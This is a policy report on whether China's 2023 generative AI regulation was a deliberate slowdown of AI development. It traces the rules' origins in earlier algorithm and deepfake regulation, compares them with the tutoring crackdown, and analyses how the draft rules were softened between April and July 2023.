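# Was China's Generative AI Regulation Meant to Slow Its Own AI Development?

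## What would count as a deliberate slowdown

On August 15, 2023, China became the first country with binding rules in force specifically for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The rules apply to chatbots and similar services open to the public in mainland China. They hold the companies behind these services responsible for what the software produces and require many of them to undergo a government security assessment. Specialists still disagree about what the government was trying to do. The legal scholars Abiri and Huang argued in *A Red Flag?* (2023) that Beijing had chosen to slow generative AI, mainly for domestic political reasons. Others see the rules as ordinary caution about a new product, an extension of Chinese censorship, or a signal to industry that it could go ahead.

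The disagreement matters outside China because whenever anyone proposes slowing AI down, others object that China won't. The American journalist Derek Thompson sets out the argument in four steps in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026): the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot do so unless China slows down too; China won't; therefore the United States can't. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters on September 15, 2026, that a moratorium was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). The argument was already common in 2023, when the Pentagon's chief information officer opposed a pause by saying, "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop." According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI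 race*, American fears of losing an AI race date back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

A deliberate slowdown in 2023 would be a counterexample to the claim that China won't slow down. It would also complicate the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that this dynamic is real. But a government that slows its own AI without asking anything in return is acting as if racing were not always its best move.

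Such a counterexample would have limits as evidence. Beijing's choices in 2023 are weak evidence of what it would choose in 2026, when much more is at stake. A government that restrains itself for its own reasons may also still refuse to do so by agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It also matters which activity the government slowed. The race argument is about building more capable models, so it would be almost unaffected if Beijing had kept chatbots away from the public while Chinese laboratories trained new models at full speed.

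### The agencies and the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, including what people in China can read and watch online. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the CAC grew from a manager of online content into the dominant regulator of technology companies between 2020 and 2022. The CAC published the first draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023 and leads generative AI regulation today.

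Seven agencies signed the final rules. The CAC signed first, followed by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency responsible for promoting growth. Singer and Sheehan give this order some weight because the sequence of signatures on a major Chinese regulation partly reflects bureaucratic influence.

China's central government issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Interim Measures) in July 2023. Chinese rules are usually labeled "interim" when regulators expect to revise them. Article 4 prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism, and false and harmful information. Article 9 gives a provider the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content, so a company answers for its chatbot's output much as a publisher would. If a provider refuses to correct a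 violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The measures also commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security, and they encourage domestic algorithms, chips and software platforms.

In filing (*bei'an*), the CAC assesses and records a service offered to the public that runs on the provider's own model. Applications that call a model already filed with the CAC go through a lighter local procedure called registration (*dengji*). A service is legally required to undergo a security assessment if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it could sway or organize large numbers of people.

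### Four hypotheses

In this report, development means research and model training, and deployment means offering models to users. A state can slow one without slowing the other, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating them. Abiri and Huang themselves write of slowing development in one place and of "the development and deployment of generative AI" in another.

A deliberate slowdown of development would mean that Beijing wanted Chinese laboratories to make slower progress. It might have feared the technology itself, or wanted time to understand it. This hypothesis would weaken the race argument most, but it is also the hardest to establish because it has to be consistent with the 2030 goal.

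A more modest kind of deliberate slowdown would affect only public deployment. The government would be content for companies to train powerful models but would want the public to get them later, or to get fewer of them. Worry about jobs could be a motive. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes a sharp rise in worry about AI displacing workers, which has apparently reached senior Communist Party officials. By Sheehan's account, that worry grew over the past two years, and Chinese leaders had been notably relaxed before then. It may therefore help explain later policy, but it is a poor explanation of a rule from 2023.

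Under the hypothesis of ordinary caution, the government wants to prevent particular harms and accepts some delay in order to do so. Zou and Zhang read the Interim Measures in roughly this way in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, as an attempt to mitigate various risks. In China the most prominent of these harms is political, so content control, the Party-state's management of what information the public can see, also fits this hypothesis. A censor who holds back a chatbot until it stops discussing forbidden subjects is trying to suppress those subjects, and the delay is a side effect.

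The last hypothesis, promotion with control of outputs, is that the government wants AI to advance quickly and spread widely, but also wants some control over what the models generate. Such a government pursues progress and treats unnecessary delay as a policy failure, whereas a cautious regulator only tolerates progress as long as the harms stay within limits.

These categories overlap a little. Companies earn money from public services and learn from their users, so a long delay in deployment also hinders development. Different agencies may also fit different hypotheses. The CAC could have wanted caution, or even a deliberate slowdown, while the NDRC pushed for growth, and the final text could have been a compromise between them.

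### Intended and foreseen effects

Officials can foresee and accept an effect of a policy without adopting the policy to produce that effect. A city that lowers a speed limit to prevent deaths knows that journeys will take longer, but it could leave the limit alone if safer junctions saved as many lives for the same money. If a city instead charges drivers to reduce traffic in the centre, the charge would fail if everyone paid and kept driving. Traffic may fall by the same amount in both cities, but only the second adopted its policy for that purpose.

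A slowdown is deliberate if policymakers would have considered the policy a failure had AI development continued at full speed, even with all their other aims met. Suppose a Chinese company invented a free filter that blocked every forbidden answer from its chatbot and took a day to install. A regulator that only wanted to control content could then approve the chatbot, but one that wanted to slow AI would need another way to do it.

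Some cases fall in between. An official might privately have welcomed the extra time but would have written the same rule anyway. Under this test, that still counts as caution, because the delay played no part in the decision.

A burdensome rule therefore does not prove by itself that the government meant to slow AI. Abiri and Huang infer that intention largely from how heavy the duties are, and the duties are heavy. That burden shows how much the rule's makers were willing to sacrifice, but they could have had any of several aims. Singer and Sheehan point out that during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 the Chinese government was willing to wreck industries worth tens of billions of dollars, including for-profit tutoring, for the sake of ideological control. A government with that record might well impose a burdensome rule on chatbots purely to police their answers.

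Better evidence of a deliberate slowdown comes from the alternatives that officials rejected. If they knew that a less burdensome rule would serve the stated aim equally well and still chose the more burdensome one, a wish for delay is one possible explanation. Chinese academics proposed less burdensome rules in 2023. Wang Liming, one of the drafters of China's civil code, suggested borrowing from medical liability, so that a provider would be less liable, or not liable at all, for flaws that the technology of the day could not avoid. Even a flat refusal of that idea would not prove that officials wanted delay. They might have thought that companies facing less liability would filter less carefully, in which case the lighter rule would not have served the aim equally well. They might also have worried about being blamed for the first scandal.

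### What each hypothesis predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to find under each hypothesis. These are tendencies, and a single exception refutes nothing.

| Evidence | Slowdown of development | Slowdown of public deployment | Caution or content control | Promotion with control of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules reach research? | Yes, with limits on training and laboratory work | No, or only lightly | Only where research bears on a stated harm | No, with an explicit exemption |
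| Which way do revisions of a draft go? | Toward tighter limits on research | Duties before release stay heavy or grow | Duties that prevent little harm drop out | Toward lighter duties and more support |
| Approval rates and speed | Few new models, whatever their answers | Few and slow, even among services that meet the standard | Slow at first, quicker with experience | Quick for any service whose outputs pass |
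| Subsidies | The state cuts or withholds them | Research may get money; consumer services do not | No clear prediction | Generous, for research and for adoption |
| Reaction to falling behind | The limits stay | Limits on release stay | Some easing where the harm is small | Prompt easing and more money |
| Internal documents | Slower progress is a goal | Slower public uptake is a goal | Delay is an acceptable cost | Delay is a problem to solve |
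| A cheaper rule with the same stated aim | Officials reject it | Officials reject it if it speeds up release | Officials adopt it if they trust it | Officials adopt it readily |

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence, but they are the hardest to get, so most of the argument has to rely on other kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead. A low approval rate may mean that the CAC wants few chatbots, or that it has too few staff. A high rate may overstate the CAC's willingness to approve chatbots, since companies that expect a refusal may never apply. Subsidies often come from a ministry or a city government that had no role in the rules, so they are better evidence about the Chinese state as a whole than about the regulator.

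How a government reacts to falling behind is useful evidence of whether it wants a slowdown, because delay is especially harmful then. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If they are right, a deliberate slowdown was unlikely in 2023, because ChatGPT had just shown Chinese leaders how far ahead American companies were. It would be more plausible later, once those leaders had recovered their confidence.

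Article 2 of the Interim Measures also complicates the first row, because it exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, judged in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that this greatly reduced the compliance burden on companies while they develop their models. But Article 7 requires a provider's training data to come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and any use of personal information to have consent or another legal basis. A company that plans to release its model eventually has to consider these rules while it is still training.

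### Weighing two pieces of evidence

A small calculation shows how much work a piece of evidence can do. Every number in it is illustrative. Take two hypotheses, a deliberate slowdown of development and ordinary caution, and start from even odds, which is generous to the slowdown given the 2030 goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then takes this form:

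odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under slowdown ÷ probability of the evidence under caution)

The first piece of evidence is a strict rule for chatbots. A government that wanted to slow AI would very probably write one, say with probability 0.9, but a merely cautious government with China's habits of censorship would probably write one too, say with probability 0.8. The odds of a deliberate slowdown therefore go from 1 to 1.125, and its probability from 50% to about 53%. On these numbers, the strictness that most people notice first about the Interim Measures is very weak evidence of a deliberate slowdown.

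The research exemption is different. A government trying to hold back its laboratories would seldom exempt them, so give that 0.2; a cautious one usually would, so give that 0.8. The odds fall from 1.125 to about 0.28, and the probability of a slowdown drops to about 22%. Anyone who thinks a slowing government might well leave research to some other instrument can put 0.5 in place of 0.2, and the answer becomes 41%. (Multiplying in this way assumes that, under each hypothesis, the two pieces of evidence are independent. Since both came out of one drafting process, that is only roughly true.)

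Suppose instead that the hypothesis is a slowdown of deployment only. A government that wanted to keep chatbots from the public would have no reason to restrict laboratory work, so it would be about as likely to exempt research as a cautious government, with a probability of 0.8. The exemption was the strongest evidence against a slowdown of development, but it is not evidence for or against a slowdown of deployment, so the probability stays at 53%.

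Treating a slowdown of development and a slowdown of deployment as one hypothesis hides how differently the evidence affects them. If each starts with a probability of 25% and caution starts with 50%, the same evidence lowers the probability of a development slowdown to about 8% and raises that of a deployment slowdown to 33% and caution to 59%. Someone who asked only whether China was "slowing AI" would report 41%, and would miss that most of it comes from a deployment slowdown, which weakens the race argument less.

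Testing the deployment hypothesis requires evidence about release, such as how long companies wait for approval and whether the wait gets shorter. If approvals sped up markedly from year to year, and we put the probability of that at 0.3 under a deployment slowdown and 0.7 under caution, the probability of a deployment slowdown would fall from 53% in the two-way comparison to about 33%.

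## 2020 to early 2023: the technology crackdown, the first AI rules and the arrival of ChatGPT

Two years before it regulated chatbots, the Chinese government set out to shrink the private tutoring industry and largely did so within months. What officials wrote then and what happened to the tutoring companies provide a benchmark for the Interim Measures.

The tutoring rules came during a wider campaign from 2020 to 2022 against private businesses, mostly internet companies. After Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, gave a defiant speech in late 2020, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, at the last minute. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. They also opened cybersecurity investigations into the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing immediately after it listed in the United States. Singer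 and Sheehan connect these cases to President Xi Jinping's campaign against wealth inequality and to the political tightening around the Communist Party's hundredth anniversary in 2021.

None of the three is a good example of a deliberate slowdown. Regulators seem to have wanted more obedient companies, not less e-commerce or fewer taxi rides. The campaign did slow parts of the technology sector. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang writes that erratic policy unnerved investors and deterred new companies from entering consumer technology, but she counts this among the unintended consequences.

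### Tutoring: a contraction by design

Tutoring was different, partly because Xi himself chaired the meeting that adopted the policy on May 21, 2021, according to the Ministry of Education's published answers to reporters. The CPC Central Committee and State Council jointly issued it that July as *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). The stated aim was to relieve schoolchildren of excessive homework and tutoring, and their parents of the expense. The policy called for these burdens to be effectively reduced within one year, with "remarkable results" within three. The ministry also accused some tutoring companies of high prices and misconduct, according to China Daily's *Wide-ranging guideline to rein in tutoring sector* (2021).

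The Opinions are a directive to officials at every level, and most of their measures apply directly to the tutoring industry. Local authorities had to stop approving new companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education, and existing ones had to become non-profits. Online tutors that had only filed their details with the authorities now had to apply for approval, and those that failed to get it lost their licenses. Tutoring companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, listed companies could no longer invest in them, and foreign investors could not take stakes. Tutors could not teach school subjects on weekends, public holidays or school vacations. The directive also banned tutoring advertisements from the mainstream media, public places and online platforms.

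Article 24 of the Opinions also explicitly called for a "gradual and great reduction" of existing academic tutoring institutions in nine pilot cities and at least one city in each remaining province. Local officials passed the order down, and in September 2021 a plan from Shanghai's Jinshan district listed gradually reducing the sector's size among its aims.

By early 2022 the number of tutoring institutions with physical premises had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online ones from 263 to 34, according to Education Ministry figures in Zou (2022), *Number of tutoring institutions plummets*. All 25 publicly listed tutoring companies had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school students. In October the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, told the national legislature that only about 5,000 physical institutions remained, a cut of 96%, according to Zou (2022),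 *Regulation on tutoring institutions to remain for all-around development*.

Data from outside the ministry, which has reasons to exaggerate its own success, show much the same thing. In *Biting the hand that teaches*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used online job advertisements and company registrations. Within four months of the policy, job advertisements from tutoring-related companies fell by 89%, new company registrations halved and closures tripled. To separate the policy's effect from other shocks, such as the pandemic, they compared cities with many school-age children, which had larger tutoring markets to lose, with cities that had fewer. The damage was greater where there were more children. A rough calculation put the loss at about three million job openings in four months. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025), a summary of the same work, calls the policy "the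 deliberate dismantling of a large sector" and reports that hiring and new registrations stayed low through 2022.

Companies that taught art and sports also shrank, although the government was encouraging them, partly because their owners often ran academic tutoring businesses too. Even a severe contraction can therefore be unintended, and the evidence that the state meant to shrink academic tutoring comes more from the directive than from the figures. The state could destroy tutoring companies much faster than it could stop parents from hiring tutors. Huai admitted that tutors were working in hotels and coffee shops, or posing as housekeepers. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a household survey and found that the policy had increased both enrollment in private tutoring and spending on it.

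The government shrank the tutoring industry with the stated aim of reducing pressure on families. This was still a deliberate slowdown by the test used in this report, because officials would have counted a flourishing tutoring industry as a failure. Beijing could likewise slow AI deliberately to protect jobs or political stability. If it had handled AI as it handled tutoring, we would expect a written order to reduce activity, a freeze on approvals, restrictions on investment and a sponsor at the top of the Party. The Interim Measures contain no order to reduce activity, and they encourage domestic algorithms and chips.

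That is stronger evidence against a slowdown on the scale of the tutoring ban than against a mild one. Slowing an industry takes less force than dismantling it, and after the market damage of 2021 the government might have preferred to slow AI quietly.

### From news feeds to the algorithm registry

During the same years, the CAC wrote China's first binding rules on AI, which grew out of an older dispute over who chooses the news. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) links the rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what each user of an app sees next, back to Toutiao. By 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, whose company ByteDance later created TikTok, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. Within weeks the People's Daily,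 the Party's main newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever.

In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and another regulator permanently banned a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. The industry had real abuses, including deceptive medical advertisements and sexual content that one app's staff added to feeds whenever user numbers dropped. But Sheehan argues that the Party objected mainly to losing editorial control. It had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had given that decision to an algorithm.

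The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect on March 1, 2022. By then, the rules also covered concerns raised by others. A 2020 magazine article about delivery riders endangered by the algorithms that set their routes had caused a public outcry, so the rules protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by software. They also let users switch off personalized recommendations and bar companies from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation, also includes duties that reflect the rules' origin. Companies must spread "positive energy" and fill front pages and lists of popular searches with material that fits "mainstream value orientations."

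The rules also created the algorithm registry, the database behind the later filing system for chatbots. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion had to submit a description of it and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching the service. If the paperwork was complete, regulators had 30 working days to issue a filing number. The maximum fine under the rules for many violations, including failure to file, was 100,000 yuan, about $16,000 at the time. Because companies could launch before filing, the original registry is unlikely to have been a tool for slowing them down.

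The registry's function later changed. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, describe today's registry as a system of approval before a product reaches the market, with a separate track for large models. This approval step can delay a product. They also find that local governments use the registry to attract AI companies. Shenzhen, for example, has offered subsidies of up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

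### Deepfakes and the question of who needs an assessment

The second set of rules began with a video from February 2019, in which an internet user put one actress's face onto another's body in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video spread immediately and set off arguments about consent and copyright. Within months legislators had amended a draft of the civil code to ban such fabrications where they infringed a person's rights to their likeness. The CAC meanwhile asked an industry alliance to study deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Sheehan reports that Chinese companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis", which the regulators then defined much more broadly.

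The deep synthesis rules covered text-generating software, including chatbots. AGORA's archived translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among its examples. Three agencies signed the rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules took effect on January 10, 2023, seven months before the Interim Measures. Providers had to verify users' real identities, review both what users typed and what the software produced, and report illegal content. They had to label output that might mislead the public, including text from "smart dialogue" services. Companies that supplied the underlying technology also had to file in the registry.

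The CAC therefore already had a good deal of legal authority over chatbots' answers when ChatGPT appeared. Its decision to write another set of rules might suggest a motive beyond controlling those answers, but it also fits the agency's habits. Sheehan describes Chinese technology regulation as highly iterative, because officials issue a rule quickly, see which parts work and then issue another.

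Both sets of rules rely on an older test, whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities." An early form appeared in a 2017 rule on new technology for online news, which DigiChina also translated. The CAC spelled the test out a year later, in regulations translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). The regulations covered forums, microblogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to a particular action. Providers had to assess their own security and submit a report before launch. Officials reviewed the report on paper and could inspect the company, provided they did not disrupt its normal business.

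The Interim Measures kept the registry and the opinion test. Labeling led to a separate regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites both the algorithm rules and the deep synthesis rules as part of its legal basis. Singer and Sheehan add that CAC staff had learned from the earlier rules what information to request from AI companies and which demands the companies could technically meet.

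This history makes content control a more likely explanation for the filing system than a deliberate slowdown. Officials designed the system's main components for news feeds, face-swapping and online forums, before large language models were a public issue in China. They may still have meant to use those components for a new purpose in 2023, since a test vague enough to cover nearly any popular service gives them a great deal of discretion.

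### Why ChatGPT worried the Party

Without competitive elections, the Party has to justify its rule in other ways. Zhang names growth, stability and nationalism as sources of its legitimacy, and ChatGPT affected all three. Generative AI could bring growth to an economy that needed it, and the leading product was American, which hurt national pride and made catching up urgent. Both were reasons to help Chinese AI companies. But stability was a reason to restrain them, because a chatbot that answers freely might discuss subjects that censors had spent years removing from the Chinese internet. Zhang concludes that Beijing controlled information strictly and regulated almost everything else in ways that favored the industry.

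She argues that China acted early on AI mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2023) likewise identifies information control as a central goal of the algorithm rules, the deep synthesis rules and the draft generative AI rules.

In November and December 2022, people in China protested publicly against the government's Zero COVID lockdowns, in what became known as the white paper protests. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the protests exposed cracks in social stability and so made economic recovery more urgent, which favored looser regulation. The protests could also have made the government more nervous about software that could spread criticism. Both effects are plausible, and they may have operated at the same time in different agencies.

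The CAC had its own reasons to treat chatbots as a content problem. Regulating content was its original job, and it had widened its powers partly through what Sheehan calls "technocratic land grabs." Chatbots produced text for the public, which gave it a chance to expand further. It had published the drafts of both earlier AI rules in its name alone, and other ministries signed only the final versions.

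Sheehan also finds that Xi and other top leaders set the general direction of AI policy, but that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and researchers at technology companies were the key people in shaping these rules. In the case of tutoring, by contrast, Xi chaired the decisive meeting. This difference is some evidence against the idea that the AI rules carried out a decision by the national leadership to slow AI. Officials at the CAC may still have wanted a slower pace for their own reasons.

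### The reported ban of February 2023

On February 22, 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through third parties. It said technology companies would also have to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own. Many other outlets carried the story, including The Business Post (*China tells big tech cos not to offer ChatGPT services*, 2023) and the Indian news site ThePrint.

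Lee's and Zhang's accounts both trace back to Nikkei and its unnamed sources, so the evidence is weaker than the number of reports makes it look. *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'*, a South Korean article by Lee, relies on the Nihon Keizai Shimbun, which belongs to the same publishing group as Nikkei Asia. Zhang's academic article states the prohibition as fact and cites the Nikkei report. None of these accounts cites a published order or a named official.

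The report is still credible. Nikkei said its sources had direct knowledge of the instruction, and one said Tencent had blocked access to ChatGPT within its messaging app, WeChat. Two days before the story appeared, the state-owned China Daily had warned on social media that ChatGPT could lend "a helping hand to the US government" in spreading disinformation. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China, so an instruction to close the unofficial routes would have been a small step.

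Some versions went further than the original. Tech Wire Asia's headline, *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services*, implies that Beijing had forbidden Chinese companies to build competitors. According to Nikkei's sources, they only had to report first. Several were openly building them. Earlier in February, Nikkei Asia had run a story headlined "Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu join the ChatGPT rush." In March, the search company Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited number of invited users.

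If the report is accurate, it is good evidence that regulators feared uncensored answers, but not much evidence about whether they wanted to slow Chinese AI, since keeping out a foreign chatbot also protects domestic companies from their strongest competitor. The requirement to report before launch is more relevant because it shows that officials wanted a say in when and how chatbots reached the public. However, they would have wanted that whether their aim was to censor chatbots or to delay deployment.

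### One answer at a time

The Party may not have needed to fear chatbots very much. A social media post can reach millions of people, who can see that others have read it too, whereas a chatbot answers one person at a time. Singer and Sheehan argue that a chatbot saying something forbidden about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen protests therefore does not threaten ideological control in the way that a viral post does. They suggest that Chinese officials may have come to agree, which could help explain why regulation eased somewhat between 2023 and 2025.

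The argument is more persuasive about protest than about belief. People who act together usually need to know that others share their views, but a popular chatbot with a consistent slant could give much the same answer to millions of people separately, and any of them could post a screenshot. The Toutiao affair also shows that the Party's concerns went beyond viral content. Toutiao gave every user a different feed, and the Party objected partly because these private feeds broke up the single public account of events that it wanted everyone to share.

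But if officials accepted the argument, they had less reason to hold back chatbots over their content. A regulator interested only in censorship should then have been willing to tolerate some errors and approve services faster.

### Does control follow confidence?

Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Beijing's control over companies depends on its confidence in both the economy and China's technology. Leaders feel able to discipline companies and insist on ideology when both look strong, but give up some control when both look weak because they need those companies. On this view, the crackdown ended largely because ChatGPT, a slowing economy and the American export controls of October 2022 had undermined leaders' confidence.

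The table shows their periods up to early 2025 alongside growth figures from the same paper. The last column, on content control, was added for this report to test whether censorship followed the same cycle.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economic growth | Treatment of technology companies | Content control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | Toutiao blocked in 2018; opinion test defined the same year |
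| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations, a halted listing | Algorithm and deep synthesis rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Looser | ChatGPT reportedly kept off Chinese platforms |

The treatment of companies fits the pattern fairly well. In 2017 Chinese startups received 48% of global equity funding for AI startups, up from 11% a year earlier, and regulators mostly left them alone. By the time of the crackdown, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed strict rules would do little harm to progress.

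The cycle fits content control much less well. The CAC punished Toutiao and extended its security assessments during the supposedly permissive period, and the reported action against ChatGPT came when leaders felt China was behind. Singer and Sheehan mention early worries about algorithms and deepfakes but describe the response as preliminary. Censorship looks more like a constant, and the cycle seems to determine how much additional burden companies have to bear.

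The timing also doesn't quite fit. Singer and Sheehan date the change to early 2020, but the economy grew only 2.3% that year, and the strong figure they cite is for 2021. Leaders may have acted because they expected a recovery. Other causes included the Party's anniversary and Xi's growing personal power. Zhang's account suggests that leaders later loosened controls partly because they had seen what the crackdown did to the market and did not want to repeat it, whatever they thought of Chinese technology.

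The thesis has only a few turning points to explain, so it is easy to fit to events after they have happened. The clearest refutation would be a lasting increase in the burden on AI companies while leaders believed that China was behind and the economy was weak. The increase would have to last because Singer and Sheehan allow for delay. They explain the strict draft of April 2023, which appeared five months after ChatGPT, as regulators following their established playbook. A few months is a reasonable delay for a bureaucracy, but if the delay could be two years, the thesis would fit almost any sequence of events. Several years of loosening while leaders were confident and growth was strong would count against it just as clearly.

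A fair test also needs evidence of leaders' confidence that is independent of the policies, such as speeches or internal assessments written before the rules changed. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it infers from a crackdown that leaders felt strong and then uses that feeling to explain the crackdown.

A rival explanation is that Chinese regulators respond to incidents. An interview led to the campaign against Toutiao, and a face-swapped video led to the rules on deepfakes. An article about delivery riders led to protections for workers, and ChatGPT led to rules for chatbots. If such incidents predicted the timing and severity of new rules, leaders' confidence would add nothing to the explanation. The thesis's two factors, leaders' confidence and the state of the economy, also moved together until early 2025, so it is unclear from that period which mattered more. Since then,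 according to Singer and Sheehan themselves, confidence has recovered while the economy has stayed weak, so their thesis no longer gives a clear prediction.

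## April to July 2023: how the draft rules were rewritten

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on April 11, 2023, and took public comments until May 10. According to the official Chinese text of the final rules, a CAC meeting approved them on May 23, and the heads of the CAC and six other agencies signed them on July 10. The final rules, which the government published on July 13, were much milder than the draft. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, ranks them among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history.

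The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with an English version of the Chinese central government's final text.

| Subject | Draft of April 11 | Final text of July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the mainland public (Art. 2) | Services to the mainland public, with an explicit exemption for research, development and use that do not reach the public (Art. 2) |
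| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve quality and increase those four properties (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Forbidden answers | Filter them, and within three months prevent a repeat by further training or similar methods (Art. 15) | Promptly stop and remove them, correct the model by further training or similar methods, and report to regulators; no deadline (Art. 14) |
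| Real names | Providers must require users' real identities (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service, before it opens to the public (Art. 6) | Only services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities (Art. 17) |
| Development and security | State support for innovation in basic AI technology (Art. 3) | Equal emphasis on development and security, "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and support for chips, computing and public training data (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |
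| Penalties where no other law sets them | Warnings and correction orders; in serious cases, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings, correction orders and suspension; no fine (Art. 21) |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values; list of banned subjects (Art. 4) | Must uphold core socialist values; similar list (Art. 4) |
| Responsibility for answers | The provider, as producer of the generated content (Art. 5) | The provider, as producer of online information content (Art. 9) |

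Several smaller changes also favored companies. The agencies dropped a ban on profiling users from what they typed, and they required providers to prevent addiction only among minors. A provider that caught a user breaking the law could now issue a warning instead of cutting off the service. But providers now also had to report illegal content to regulators and sign service agreements with registered users.

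### Changes that mattered less than they seemed

The change in scope was smaller than many English-language readers thought. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, to public services. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023), Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, wrote that Article 2 seemed to cover research, but that all the later duties fell on providers of products and services.

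Sun and Zeng (2023) argued in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the translation was misleading. They read the Chinese text as applying only to those who served the public, which would exclude a laboratory that released nothing. The Japanese scholar Kawashima (2025) describes the draft as covering everything from development to the provision of services in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"). Both readings can be right if the draft regulated development only by companies that went on to serve the public.

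Duan and colleagues nevertheless treat the explicit exemption as a concession to public comments. It did settle a doubt for businesses, which could not be sure under the draft whether a chatbot licensed only to a company's own staff counted as a service to "the public." Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC's WeChat account later carried an expert opinion supporting such internal use. But because the draft may never have covered laboratories, the exemption is weak evidence that officials changed their minds about them between April and July.

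The agencies deleted the real-name clause, but this probably changed nothing because the deep synthesis rules already required identity checks. Jia and Wang (2023), however, concluded in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously.

The narrower security assessment requirement was a real concession, but mostly to services that few people in Beijing were worried about. Under the draft, a tool for generating product photographs needed an assessment just as a general chatbot did. Under the final text, the photograph tool no longer needed one, but Baidu and its competitors still did, because a popular chatbot could plainly influence public opinion. Jia and Wang also noticed that the clause no longer explicitly required providers to complete the assessment before launch, though the 2018 regulations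 on such assessments already required this.

The political requirements stayed strict. The agencies rewrote the list of banned content without making it noticeably shorter. For example, they dropped the ban on content that might upset the economic order and added one on content that harms the nation's image. But they replaced "false information" with information that is "fake and harmful," so on a natural reading, an innocent factual mistake no longer violates that clause.

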